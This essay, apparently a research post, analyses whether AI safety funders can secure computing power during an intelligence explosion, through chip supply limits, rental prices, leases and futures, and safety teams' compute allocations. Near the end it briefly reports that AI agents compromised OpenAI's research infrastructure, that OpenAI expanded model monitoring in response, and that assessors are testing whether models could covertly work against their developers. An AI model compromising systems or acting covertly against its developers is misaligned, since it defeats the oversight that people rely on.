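| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.45 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.65 |
| World FPV drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.19 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.70 |

Denain and Rivière conclude that shocks speed up growth by 1.4 to 2.2 times "in the most comparable cases". This range covers the planes, tanks and shells, but leaves out rubber, which is far above it, and FPV drones (small drones that a pilot steers through a video link), which are below it.

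It makes sense to leave out rubber because an industry that starts from almost nothing can grow enormously in its first year, and its average growth is then a poor guide to what happens next. Output of the main wartime type rose 49-fold in 1943, 3.7-fold in 1944 and only 13% in 1945. The figure of 32% a year for drones is puzzling, because Denain and Rivière also write that FPV production went from small workshops to over 2 million a year, which would take much faster growth. The row may describe a broader category of drones.

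AI compute already grows 2.5-fold a year, so the range implies growth of 3.5-fold to 5.5-fold a year. Including all six cases would widen this to between about 3-fold and nearly 12-fold. American tanks are the closest match because their output was already growing about as fast as AI compute is now, and their ratio of 1.74 gives about 4.3-fold. Growth of 5.5-fold is hard to believe, since none of the six industries grew that fast even after the shock.

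A higher growth rate also takes time to make a difference. If it began at once, then after three years new compute would be arriving 2.7 to 10.6 times as fast as on the present trend. If it began only after two years, when the first additional factories opened, new compute would be arriving 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast by the same date. Denain and Rivière argue similarly that robot output can't rise far above its trend until new factories are ready.

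### Why chips are a harder case

The buying rush of 2023 may already have been the demand shock for AI chips. If so, the present 2.5-fold growth is a post-shock rate, and multiplying it again would count the same shock twice.

In 1940 the United States also had a lot of idle industrial capacity left over from the Depression, which had cut manufacturing output by a third. The car industry's output was worth nearly 30 times the aircraft industry's, so converting even part of it added a lot of capacity. AI chips already use nearly all the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, which leaves almost nothing to convert.

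Logic dies are the exception, because most of the advanced ones still go into phones, PCs and other products. A government could order TSMC to make AI chips instead, much as Roosevelt's government stopped car production. But those dies would have to wait for memory and packaging. Memory makers could convert some ordinary production to high-bandwidth memory, though they would still need to stack and test it. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would also have to cooperate, since most of the important factories are there and no single government controls them all.

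The supply of equipment is also harder to expand, because so few companies can make it. During the war, companies such as International Silver, which made tableware, could switch to shell casings and bazooka parts. Nobody has a spare factory that could switch to making mirrors for ASML's EUV machines. Denain and Rivière themselves expect production of a scarce robot part to grow 10- to 30-fold after a shock, partly because making it takes much less precision than making semiconductors and doesn't require a cleanroom.

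The tank figures count vehicles, but AI compute also grows through better designs and AI's rising share of factory output. An emergency wouldn't necessarily speed up either of those. If the entire speed-up had to come from more wafers, TSMC's capacity for advanced wafers would have to grow by 75% to 175% a year instead of about 25%.

Emergency powers would help most with the early stages of building a fab. In the United States, eliminating permits and other preparation would save 14 months by Exyte's estimate, and matching Taiwan's construction time of 13 months instead of taking 24 would save another 11, for a total of 25. Even then, if installing and qualifying the tools took another 18 months, as it seems to at TSMC's second Arizona fab, volume production would still be 31 months away. Full output would come one to two years after that.

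Denain and Rivière note, however, that demand for a technology that could replace much of human labour might be larger than any wartime demand, which would give companies stronger reasons to remove every obstacle. They aren't sure whether the wartime cases are too optimistic or too pessimistic for robots. For chips, the wartime cases are more likely to be too optimistic, at least over the first two years.

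### When AI can do physical work

AI systems might eventually remove the need for human builders and factory workers. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe how robots could build factories that make more robots, which build more factories. They expect this process to start later than an intelligence explosion and to go more slowly at first.

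Physical work would be automated later than AI research because it is harder to automate. AI research is a fairly narrow set of tasks, all done on computers, and it leaves a large record of code and documents that an AI system can learn from. Physical jobs vary much more, and collecting data on them is expensive.

A feedback loop in hardware would run more slowly than one in software because each round takes longer. A company can run millions of copies of a capable AI system once the system is trained, but a company that designed a perfect humanoid robot would still need years to make millions of them. Robots also improve more slowly. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, and robots perhaps every one to four years.

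Before robots can do everything, AI systems could direct human workers. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI could watch their work and advise them in real time. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. They assume that individual workers become twice as productive, that better management triples what firms produce, and that the number of manual workers doubles as office workers who have lost their jobs move into manual work.

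Chip factories would probably gain much less than this, because the threefold improvement comes from bringing average firms up to the level of the best, and TSMC is already one of the best. Extra workers also can't replace a missing lithography machine. AI-directed labour should help more with construction, where experienced workers are scarce.

Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving who discussed the subject on Forethought's podcast, has estimated how fast a fully automated economy could grow. His series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, uses government tables that record what each American industry buys from every other. For 398 industries, he looks for the fastest growth rate, g, that satisfies

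x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x is the list of every industry's yearly output. Ax is the part that other industries use up as materials, and Dx replaces worn-out equipment. K is the equipment and buildings needed for each dollar of yearly output, so gKx is the new capital needed to grow at rate g. Together these uses take up all output, leaving nothing for people to consume.

Suppose a single industry spends 50 cents of every dollar of output on materials and 5 cents on replacing old equipment, and needs 80 cents' worth of capital for each dollar of yearly output. Then g is (1 − 0.5 − 0.05)/0.8, or about 0.56 a year, and the industry doubles in about 15 months.

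Binder assumes that technology stays the same apart from the automation itself. The table shows how his result changes as he adds more realistic assumptions, with factories running around the clock as in a wartime emergency.

| Assumption added | Growth rate per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computers replace workers at a cost | 0.79 | 11 months |
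| Mining and energy become more expensive | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Equipment takes 1 month to become useful, and buildings take 6 | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

These rates would be extremely fast for a whole economy but slow for AI compute, which now doubles in about nine months. Compute can outgrow the economy as long as it uses a rising share of other industries' output. Binder's delays are also much shorter than a chipmaker's. He argues that the average piece of capital sits idle for only about half the construction time, since the last parts are installed just before a factory opens. Even so, a leading-edge fab would be among the slowest things for his robots to build.

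The table describes an economy that already produces the right mix of goods for fast growth. Machinery is 1.1% of American output today, and would be about 17% in Binder's fastest-growing economy. To estimate how long the change would take, Binder modelled each industry's growth from its present size. He used energy production as the best single measure of progress, because everything requires energy and power plants are slow to expand. In his model, energy production couldn't double within two years of full automation, even if the economy reinvested everything it could.

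With realistic construction delays, the first doubling of energy production takes roughly four years. If half of output goes into investment and the average delay is six months, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3 years. Scrapping shops and offices for their materials would save a few months at most.

Binder's four years begin only once machines can do all physical work, which Davidson and Hadshar expect to happen after AI has automated most office work. An automated economy could eventually build an enormous number of chip factories, but probably too late to help in the first year or two of an intelligence explosion. This could be wrong, mainly if AI quickly invented a very different way of making things. Davidson and Hadshar mention nanotechnology, in which tiny machines would build larger objects.

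### New hardware in a one-year intelligence explosion

Suppose an intelligence explosion lasts a year, and the world's stock of AI compute was already on track to grow 2.5-fold in that time. New hardware equal to 1.5 times the starting stock would arrive during the year, almost all of it from factories that people had decided to build years earlier.

Suppose governments and companies try to make more chips from 1 January. An extra wafer started that day takes about five months to become finished chips. Shipping and installation might take another three, so the first extra chips would be in use in September. The table shows the effect if chips then arrive faster than planned for the rest of the year.

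| Extra chips arriving from September | Increase in compute stock on 31 December | Increase in total computing done during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 1% |
| 50% | 13% | 3% |
| 100% | 26% | 6% |

The last column is low because the extra chips work for at most four months of the year, and most of them for much less. A 100% increase is also very unlikely, since the extra chips would need memory and packaging from factories that are already full. If operators could install chips within weeks, as CoreWeave has reported doing, doubling deliveries would add about 13% to the year's computing instead of 6%. If AI systems somehow halved the whole eight-month delay, doubling deliveries would add 21%.

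New factories would add no chips within the year, because even in Taiwan a fab started on 1 January would still be under construction in December. Chipmakers could convert existing production lines, but common tools ordered on 1 January would arrive around the end of the year. MacAskill's plan to buy AI labour during the explosion therefore depends almost entirely on hardware that other people ordered before it began.

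A longer explosion would leave more time for a late effort. Two years would be enough for a major fab upgrade and for many data centres with their own power. In four years, some of the fabs begun at the start could reach full output.

The United States faced a similar choice in 1940. It built new munitions plants before fully using its existing ones, and critics attacked the government for this until Pearl Harbor. The new plants competed with the old ones for scarce materials, but they were worthwhile because the country had two or three years before its biggest campaigns. In a one-year explosion, building new fabs would take engineers and equipment away from working ones and produce no chips in time.

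## What late money buys when the supply of chips is fixed

If a donor starts bidding after the cut-off dates, earlier orders have already determined how much computing power the world will have, so the donor's money affects only who gets to use it.

### A share of the spending buys a share of the chips

Suppose all the compute available in a given year sells at a single price, and each buyer has a fixed sum to spend. If a safety fund spends m, its rivals spend M and the total supply is C, the price settles at (m + M)/C and the fund gets

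C × m/(m + M)

The fund's share of the compute equals its share of the spending. A fund that spends $1 billion against rivals' $99 billion gets 1% of the machines. If it waits until its money has grown tenfold, the result depends on how much its rivals' spending has grown in the meantime:

| Growth in rivals' spending | Rivals' new total | Share bought with $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | $297 billion | 3.3% |
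| 10-fold | $990 billion | 1.0% |
| 30-fold | $2,970 billion | 0.3% |

In the middle row, the fund has ten times as much money and the same 1% share of the world's compute. That share will do more work because the world will have more compute by then, but the fund's savings didn't cause that growth.

The largest hyperscalers expect their capital spending to rise by more than 60% between 2026 and 2027. At that rate, it would grow about sevenfold in four years. A small fund that grew tenfold over the same period, the low end of MacAskill and Davidson's range, would increase its share by only about 43%. A hundredfold return would increase the share 14-fold.

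AI labs' spending on compute has grown even faster. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, 3.8 times as much as a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. At that rate, spending grows tenfold in about 21 months. The company has purchase and lease commitments of $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, and $70.7 billion of that falls due in the year from October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The $1.9 billion expected from donors for AI safety in 2026 is less than 3% of that year's bill. Anthropic also had $131 billion on hand, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

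A late buyer could get less than the formula implies, because long contracts take many of the machines off the market. If contracts cover 80% of the stock and their holders won't sublet, a fund that accounts for 1% of the spending on the remainder gets only 0.2% of the world's compute. Rivals' budgets may also not be fixed, since a lab in a close race might pay almost anything to keep its machines. To get 1% of the stock, the fund has to push the price up by about 1% if other buyers' elasticity of demand is 1, but by about 5% if it is 0.2.

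### Who gives way

A fixed number of wafers can still become more AI chips if the makers of other products give some up. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reports an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm. If TSMC switched a quarter of its 3 nm smartphone wafers to AI chips, it could make about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs (the successors to Blackwell GPUs such as the B200) or 1.5 million more of Google's TPUv7s. At 2.3 H100-equivalents each, those TPUs would equal about 17% of all the AI computing power that chip companies had sold by the end of 2025.

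This reserve is shrinking. SemiAnalysis expected AI's share of 3 nm wafers to rise from just under 60% in 2026 to 86% in 2027. That would give AI over 40% more wafers even if TSMC added no capacity, but moving all the remaining wafers to AI would then add only another 16%. A donor who arrives in 2029 will probably find few 3 nm wafers left to divert from other uses.

Redirected wafers also take about eight months to become working machines, and those machines need high-bandwidth memory. This memory uses about three times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory, and the newest generation could use nearly four times as much. Each gigabyte made for an AI chip therefore means three or four fewer gigabytes for makers of phones and PCs.

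When prices rise, the most price-sensitive buyers give way to others. Rising memory prices had already weakened demand for phones, which freed some of TSMC's wafers for AI. St Hugh's College, Oxford, found that the cost of updating a computer lab had nearly doubled, according to Transformer. A safety group with a fixed grant faces a similar problem, because it gets half as much compute when rental prices double, while an AI company with fast-growing revenue can pay the higher price.

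Anthropic was a late buyer in 2026. It had planned for tenfold growth, but in the first quarter its revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of 80-fold, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic first limited how much its customers could use its models. It then rented Colossus 1 from xAI and expected to have the whole site within a month. A late buyer can get a lot of compute quickly if it has billions of dollars in revenue and a rival has spare machines.

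### What compute cost in 2026

In May 2026, Semafor reported that the hourly rent for a Blackwell chip had doubled since February. Rent for the older H100 had risen 63% in a month, according to Ornn, a startup that tracks compute prices.

Around that time, traders on the prediction market Kalshi put the chance that a B200 would rent for at least $5.91 an hour that Friday at 40%, so the price was probably a little lower. By 28 November the hourly price was $9.52, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). That suggests a further rise of more than 60% in six months, although the two figures may come from different indices.

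The next table compares the November prices with others from the same autumn. The October H100 figures come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The rest come from Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*, which covers the prices charged by SpaceX, now the owner of xAI.

| Chip | Hourly rent on 28 November 2026 | Other prices that autumn |
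|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.95 | $2.74 in transactions, $3.53 in advertisements |
| H200 | $6.88 | $6.53 in transactions, $5 from SpaceX for early 2027 |
| B200 | $9.52 | $10–12 from SpaceX for small Blackwell clusters, down from $15–15.50 |
| B300 | $10.85 | The same SpaceX offer |

The H200 has the same processor as the H100 with more and faster memory, yet it rents for more than twice as much. The extra memory may be worth that much to people running large models, or so few H200s may be rented that a few deals set the price. Either way, a fund needs to know which chip its work requires before it can say what compute will cost.

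Prices had also stopped moving together. SemiAnalysis found that contract rents for the B300 and the related GB300 fell 10% in November, the first monthly fall for many contracts. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, replied that rents were falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs but rising sharply for large blocks with fast networks, according to IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*. Musk has chips to rent out, so he has an interest in saying this. But New Street Research, an investment research firm, also saw no collapse and thought SpaceX was only bringing small customers' prices close to what Anthropic and Google already paid, according to CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (a Vietnamese report on the price cut).

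SpaceX plans to add about 10 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2027, according to IT之家's *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁* (a Chinese report on its leasing business). That is a fifth of what Dylan Patel expects the world to add that year, so rents could fall further if SpaceX can't find enough tenants.

Anthropic has paid a premium for buying compute late. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the company took delivery of $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter and told investors that this "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute on multi-year contracts. Compute cost 58 cents per dollar of revenue that quarter, up from 48 cents in the second. The company attributes much of its earlier improvement to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead.

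### Would owners rent to a safety group?

SpaceX both develops AI and rents out chips. Upstox reported that Musk agreed to lease Colossus 1 to Anthropic after he had met senior Anthropic staff and his own company had moved its training to Colossus 2. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, thought the deal showed that xAI's Grok would fall behind, because a company trying to stay at the frontier doesn't give up computing capacity (quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*). On that view, the labs most likely to rent out their chips are those that have stopped trying to lead.

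The terms matter as much as the price. Anthropic's original agreements with SpaceX ran until May 2029, but either side could end them with 90 days' notice, according to the SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026). Musk said that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The two companies have since more than doubled the deal, to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Either side can give notice on one agreement from January 2027 and on the other from March. Anthropic could pay up to $120.5 billion by 2029, but it could lose access to all the machines by the end of May 2027.

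By December 2026, Musk was looking to rent GB300 systems, but only ones already running, so that SpaceX could use all the unrented part of Colossus 2 for training. Seven months earlier, the company had a whole data centre to spare, but now it was competing with other bidders for the best chips. During an intelligence explosion, a lab would have even more reason to take back machines it had rented out, and a safety group with a 90-day lease could lose its compute just as its work became urgent.

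Cloud companies such as CoreWeave have less use of their own for the chips, so they have no obvious reason to refuse a safety group that can pay. But labs may pay more, or may already have reserved all the chips.

Safety groups can rent chips now. SpaceX has been offering a cluster of about 50,000 H200s that Anthropic reportedly doesn't intend to keep, although Musk says Anthropic wants more capacity overall. At $5 per chip-hour, the whole cluster would cost $2.2 billion a year, slightly more than all the donations expected for AI safety in 2026. A tenth of it would cost $220 million a year, which the largest funders could afford. But SpaceX has been making this offer when rents have begun to fall, so it is weak evidence of what owners would do if their own research needed every chip.

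### Obsolescence over three years

A donor who doesn't want to depend on the goodwill of chip owners has to acquire some claim on compute beforehand. The most direct way is to buy chips, but they lose value as better ones appear.

Suppose computing power per dollar doubles every two years. After three years, a dollar buys 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times as much as it does today. Chips that cost $100 million now will then compete with new ones that do the same work for $35 million. (Wear and higher electricity bills would reduce the old chips' value further.)

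Scarcity raises the value of the old chips. Let s be the price of compute in three years divided by the price on this trend. The old chips are then worth s × $35 million. They hold their value only if s is at least 2.8, which means that the price of a unit of compute doesn't fall from today's level. If the donor could have doubled the money in shares, the chips are the better investment only if s is above 5.7.

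Renting the chips out in the meantime makes a large difference. If the owner earns 40% of the purchase price in the first year, after costs, and the rent then falls along the trend, the chips bring in $88 million over three years. They are still worth $35 million at that point, so the owner has about $123 million, a return of about 7% a year without any scarcity. Chips that sit idle until an intelligence explosion lose nearly two thirds of their value unless scarcity makes up for it.

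In 2026, scarcity has kept rents high. At $9.52 an hour, an Nvidia B200 chip in constant use would bring in about $83,000 a year, more than twice its purchase price of $30,000 to $40,000, though the owner also has to pay for servers, a building and electricity. Either buyers expect rents to fall a long way, or Nvidia charges less than they would pay and makes them wait for chips.

### Five ways to hold a claim on future compute

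Suppose buyers and suppliers think that compute in three years is equally likely to be plentiful, with its price on trend (s = 1), or scarce, at five times the trend price (s = 5). Compute that costs $100 million today would then cost either $35 million or $177 million. A supplier agreeing now on a price for delivery in three years would want about the average, $106 million.

The table shows what $100 million put into each claim would be worth. The figures for shares are based on the assumption that shares either rise fivefold along with compute or fall by half.

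| Claim | Value if compute is scarce | Value if it is plentiful | What could prevent delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | $177 million, plus rent | $35 million, plus up to $88 million in rent | No site or power, or no permission to run the best models |
| Lease at a fixed price, starting in three years | $167 million | $33 million | The supplier fails to build, or ends the lease |
| Prepaid credits in dollars | $100 million | $100 million | The supplier rations its machines or goes bankrupt |
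| Compute futures | $167 million | $33 million | They pay only cash, so compute must still be for sale |
| Shares in chip or AI companies | $500 million | $50 million | The same as for futures |

The lease provides 94% as much compute as $100 million buys today, whether compute turns out to be plentiful or scarce. Money kept in the bank would buy 2.8 times today's amount if compute were plentiful, but only 57% of it if compute were scarce. The lease is therefore a good choice for a funder who expects the work to be most valuable when compute is scarce, as it would be if an intelligence explosion caused the scarcity.

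A lease is also a liability. By September, Anthropic had made at least $518 billion in commitments, about 80% of which was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to a Reuters report described in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. But its customers can leave at any time, as *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) notes. A charity would face a similar mismatch if its donations stopped halfway through a five-year lease. The right to sublet would limit the loss. *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (Salmon, 2025) describes a planned exchange on which any buyer of chip time could resell it.

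Even the largest buyers may not receive the capacity they contract for. Nearly a quarter of Anthropic's commitments depend on conditions such as the supplier finding money or a site, or include a right to terminate. The company warns investors that contracted capacity may arrive late, cost more or never arrive. One supplier, Nscale, has promised only its "best efforts" to obtain financing. If another supplier, Lambda, can't secure the lease on its building, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to it lapses. Funders can reduce the risk by paying for capacity that already exists and reserving it for later years too, but they may then pay for years they don't need.

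Prepaid credits protect the buyer only if the contract states an amount of computing, such as a million hours on a particular chip. A credit in dollars buys less whenever the supplier raises its prices. Credits in chip-hours work like the lease in the table, except that the buyer pays everything in advance and may recover little if the supplier goes bankrupt.

**Futures.** A compute future would fix a price without requiring a deal with a supplier. The buyer and seller agree on a rent for a future month. If the actual rent is higher, the seller pays the difference in cash, and if it is lower, the buyer does. CME Group (2026), a large American exchange operator, announced two such contracts in August with the data company Silicon Data, one for a month's rent of an H100 and one for a month's rent of a B200. At $9.52 an hour, a month of a B200 costs about $7,000. A fund would need 12,000 contracts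 to fix the cost of 1,000 B200s for a year. Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, plans a rival product with Ornn.

Neither trades yet. CME planned to start on 5 October, but the American regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), extended its review to 9 November. It was concerned that large suppliers or buyers could manipulate an index of GPU rents, which mostly come from private contracts, according to 金融界's *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026), a Chinese report on the delay. The regulator then added a delay of at least 60 days, so trading can't begin before early 2027, according to 聯合新聞網, citing the Financial Times. CME's chief executive objected to the long review because Kalshi already offered a similar product, according to *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026). But the Kalshi bet that Semafor described was on the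 rent a few days later, so it would be little help to a fund saving for 2029.

Even an active futures market might not protect a safety fund from a sharp rise in rents, because the indices use prices from smaller cloud companies and can't include the largest buyers' private deals. Suppose the fund has fixed a price at three times the trend. If rents for the large clusters it needs then rise to five times the trend but the index reaches only three, the contracts pay nothing, and the fund's $100 million buys 57% of today's compute instead of 94%. Traders call this basis risk. S&P Global Energy began publishing daily GPU prices in December 2026, which may eventually make the indices more reliable.

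Holders of futures can also need cash at a bad moment, because the exchange demands more collateral at once when the price moves against them. A fund with its savings in AI shares could face such a demand in a slump and have to sell the shares at low prices. And futures might not satisfy people who want to avoid encouraging new data centres, since owners who can fix their future rents should be able to borrow more cheaply and build more.

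**Shares.** Shares have the widest range of outcomes in the table, and the outcome depends heavily on the company. Expensive compute helps companies that sell chips, memory or computing time and hurts those that have to buy compute. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15% in the third quarter of 2026, mainly because of its short-term compute. Strong demand for AI can raise both the price of compute and a lab's revenue, so the lab's shares may still do well. But donors whose wealth is mostly in Anthropic shares can't count on them to keep up with rents, and they also have to bid against other donors with the same shares. They have more reason than holders of Nvidia or Micron shares to fix the price of some compute in advance.

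## Whether safety work is short of computing power

A lease or a stock of chips helps a safety group only if a shortage of computing power limits its work. The group might instead lack staff, or permission to study the models it cares about. If it lacks money rather than available hardware, it can rent chips soon after it gets a bigger grant, so its funder has little reason to order chips years ahead unless rents are likely to rise.

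### Researchers outside AI companies

There seems to be no recent public survey of how much compute independent and academic safety researchers use, or how much more they want. Grants and access schemes provide some evidence, but more about what funders offer than about what researchers lack.

The Center for AI Safety's shared cluster is an early example, dating from 2023 or before according to Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety (CAIS)* (2026). Its 256 A100s do about as much arithmetic as 80 H100s, which would cost $2.1 million a year to rent at November 2026 prices. That is about a thousandth of the donations expected for AI safety in 2026. If outside researchers need more clusters of this size, the field can fund them. The obstacle is more likely a shortage of grantmakers to choose who gets computing time.

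The Alignment Project, run by the UK's AI Security Institute, may be the largest recent scheme with published figures. In February 2026 it had over £27 million and awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. If the whole sum went to those projects, each would get £450,000 on average, or roughly $600,000. A team that spent half of this on compute could run about 12 H100s for a year, which is plenty for experiments on small models but far too little to train a large one. Some teams will have more compute than this, because the scheme also gives researchers access to computing infrastructure, as Republic World's *OpenAI, Microsoft Join UK-led Global Coalition To Safeguard AI Development* (2026) notes.

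These budgets are tight because the grants are small. Zach Stein-Perlman's estimates suggest that donors have far more money than safety organisations can use, and anyone with money could rent thousands of chips in the autumn of 2026. According to Ajeya Cotra, over 80% of Coefficient Giving's grant money went to salaries, which also suggests that most grantees were spending on staff first.

Access to models is harder to buy than computing power. An outside researcher can download some capable models and study them on rented chips, but can't do this with the leading companies' newest ones. In 2026 OpenAI announced an offer of free use of its best ChatGPT models for 100,000 academics. They can use the models to do work, but the offer doesn't let them examine the models' internal activity or training data.

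A few organisations get much closer access. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people working inside the company for four months to check whether its models could covertly work against their developers. OpenAI will give them unreleased models, snapshots from different stages of training, and the computing power to run tests. Buying hardware elsewhere could not replace this access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of Sam Altman's promise to give assessors the same access as employees.

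Access also helps companies hire the people who would otherwise assess them from outside. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, an issue of the newsletter Transformer, lists economists and philosophers who left universities for AI companies in 2026. Median pay for American professors in those fields and political science is $80,000 to $124,000, and a junior research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. These examples are weak evidence about machine learning researchers, but those researchers can also expect higher pay and better access inside a company.

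Most outside groups will probably run short of staff and access before they run short of chips. The main exceptions are academics with small grants and teams that want to train large models themselves. Reserving chips in advance would protect both from rising rental prices, but they would need someone else to pay for it.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

Safety teams inside AI companies already have access to the models, and the chips are in the company's data centres, but the teams may still get very little computing time. The best-documented case began on 5 July 2023, when OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date".

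In the full text of its announcement, OpenAI spread the 20% "over the next four years" and said that many teams would contribute to the work. The pledge covered a share of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, which might include chips on order, but none of what it acquired later. Nobody told the team how to calculate the amount, according to a source quoted in Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (2024). It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or very little until the last.

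The table shows how much these readings differ if OpenAI's compute triples each year, as its power capacity did in 2024 and 2025. The figures are average shares of the compute the company had during each year.

| Reading of the pledge | Year to July 2024 | Year to July 2025 | Year to July 2026 | Year to July 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the July 2023 compute every year | 11% | 3.7% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
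| 5% of the July 2023 compute every year | 2.7% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 20% of current compute | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

About six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received close to the promised amount of compute. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and its leaders routinely refused the team's requests for extra GPUs between budgets. In 2026 four people who had worked on or closely with the team told the New Yorker that it got 1% to 2% of the company's compute, below even the 2.7% in the table, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, which quotes the article. One researcher said that most of the team's compute was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. When Leike complained, the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, reportedly replied that the commitment had never been realistic. The researchers believed that OpenAI kept its better hardware for work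 that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

Kahn's sources disagreed about the cause. Most said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman, Altman returned, and the team lost its most influential advocate. One said the team had struggled for compute from the start. Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people.

A larger order of chips in 2021 might not have helped, because OpenAI had the hardware and decided each quarter to use it for something else.

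More compute would probably have been useful to the team, judging by a later survey of 101 OpenAI research staff. The company asked what they would give up to keep their AI coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its people. Losing 30% of the compute therefore seems about as bad as losing 40% of the staff. Suppose a team's output is C^a × L^(1 − a), where C is compute and L is the number of people. Then

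0.7^a = 0.6^(1 − a)

and a is about 0.59. Doubling the team's compute would raise its output by 50%, while doubling its staff would raise it by 33%. The questions were hypothetical and covered all kinds of research, so this is only a rough indication that safety teams would gain more from chips than from colleagues.

### What companies have promised since

Altman repeated the 20% figure in August 2024, but with a different meaning. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* describes it as at least 20% of the company's computing resources for "safety measures", which could include routine testing and content filters as well as research on controlling future systems. The figure is also a share of all the company's compute, so by 2026 it would amount to far more than a fifth of what the company had in 2023.

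In September 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, hire outside auditors and have a board committee oversee all of this, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord is voluntary and does not specify what share of compute should go to safety.

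Companies have begun to publish some figures, which at least let outsiders see changes. Anthropic estimated that safety work used 6% of its research compute during one week in July 2026, while research led by AI used about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic decides what counts as safety, and one week may not be typical. OpenAI has instead reported staff time. Its documented workweeks in safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September 2026, through new hires and transfers from other research.

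Monitoring has probably brought a more definite increase in compute. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and responded by expanding the system that monitors its models for dangerous behaviour. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that this adds an estimated 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models, so monitoring takes about a sixth of the combined total. The 20% figure is unrelated to the 2023 pledge. OpenAI could add this monitoring within weeks of the incident, without waiting for a new fab.

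### How quickly a company can move its chips

OpenAI moved a lot of chips between projects in August 2026. On 7 August it found signs that its then-unreleased Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking, so it restricted where staff could run the model. Over the next week, the allocation of GPUs to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on Astra-class models fell by 59%, according to OpenAI's September report *Research acceleration* (2026). The allocation to reinforcement learning on other models rose by 17%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

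Those percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the GPUs in this work, and that roughly an eighth of the total moved to other models within a week. By comparison, even the fastest new data centre takes months to build. However, the researchers seem to have used those GPUs mostly for other training and experiments. OpenAI concluded that compute freed by new safety controls will naturally go to other research, so a company that wants it to go to safety has to decide that in advance.

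If Anthropic doubled safety's share of its research compute from 6% to 12%, the share for everything else would drop from 94% to 88%, so other projects would lose about 6% of their compute. If the company's research compute grows fourfold a year, as its spending on compute does, those projects would be back to their old level in less than three weeks. That delay is minor in ordinary times, but it might matter to a lab in a close race.

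A safety team needs more than chips to use a larger allocation of computing power. After the July incident, OpenAI had to move much of its work into more secure computing environments, which took a lot of engineering and delayed research, though it gave safety work priority in the move. A team that suddenly gets ten times its usual compute also needs experiments ready to run. A company can avoid some of this delay by preparing the software and secure systems beforehand, at a small fraction of the cost of the hardware.

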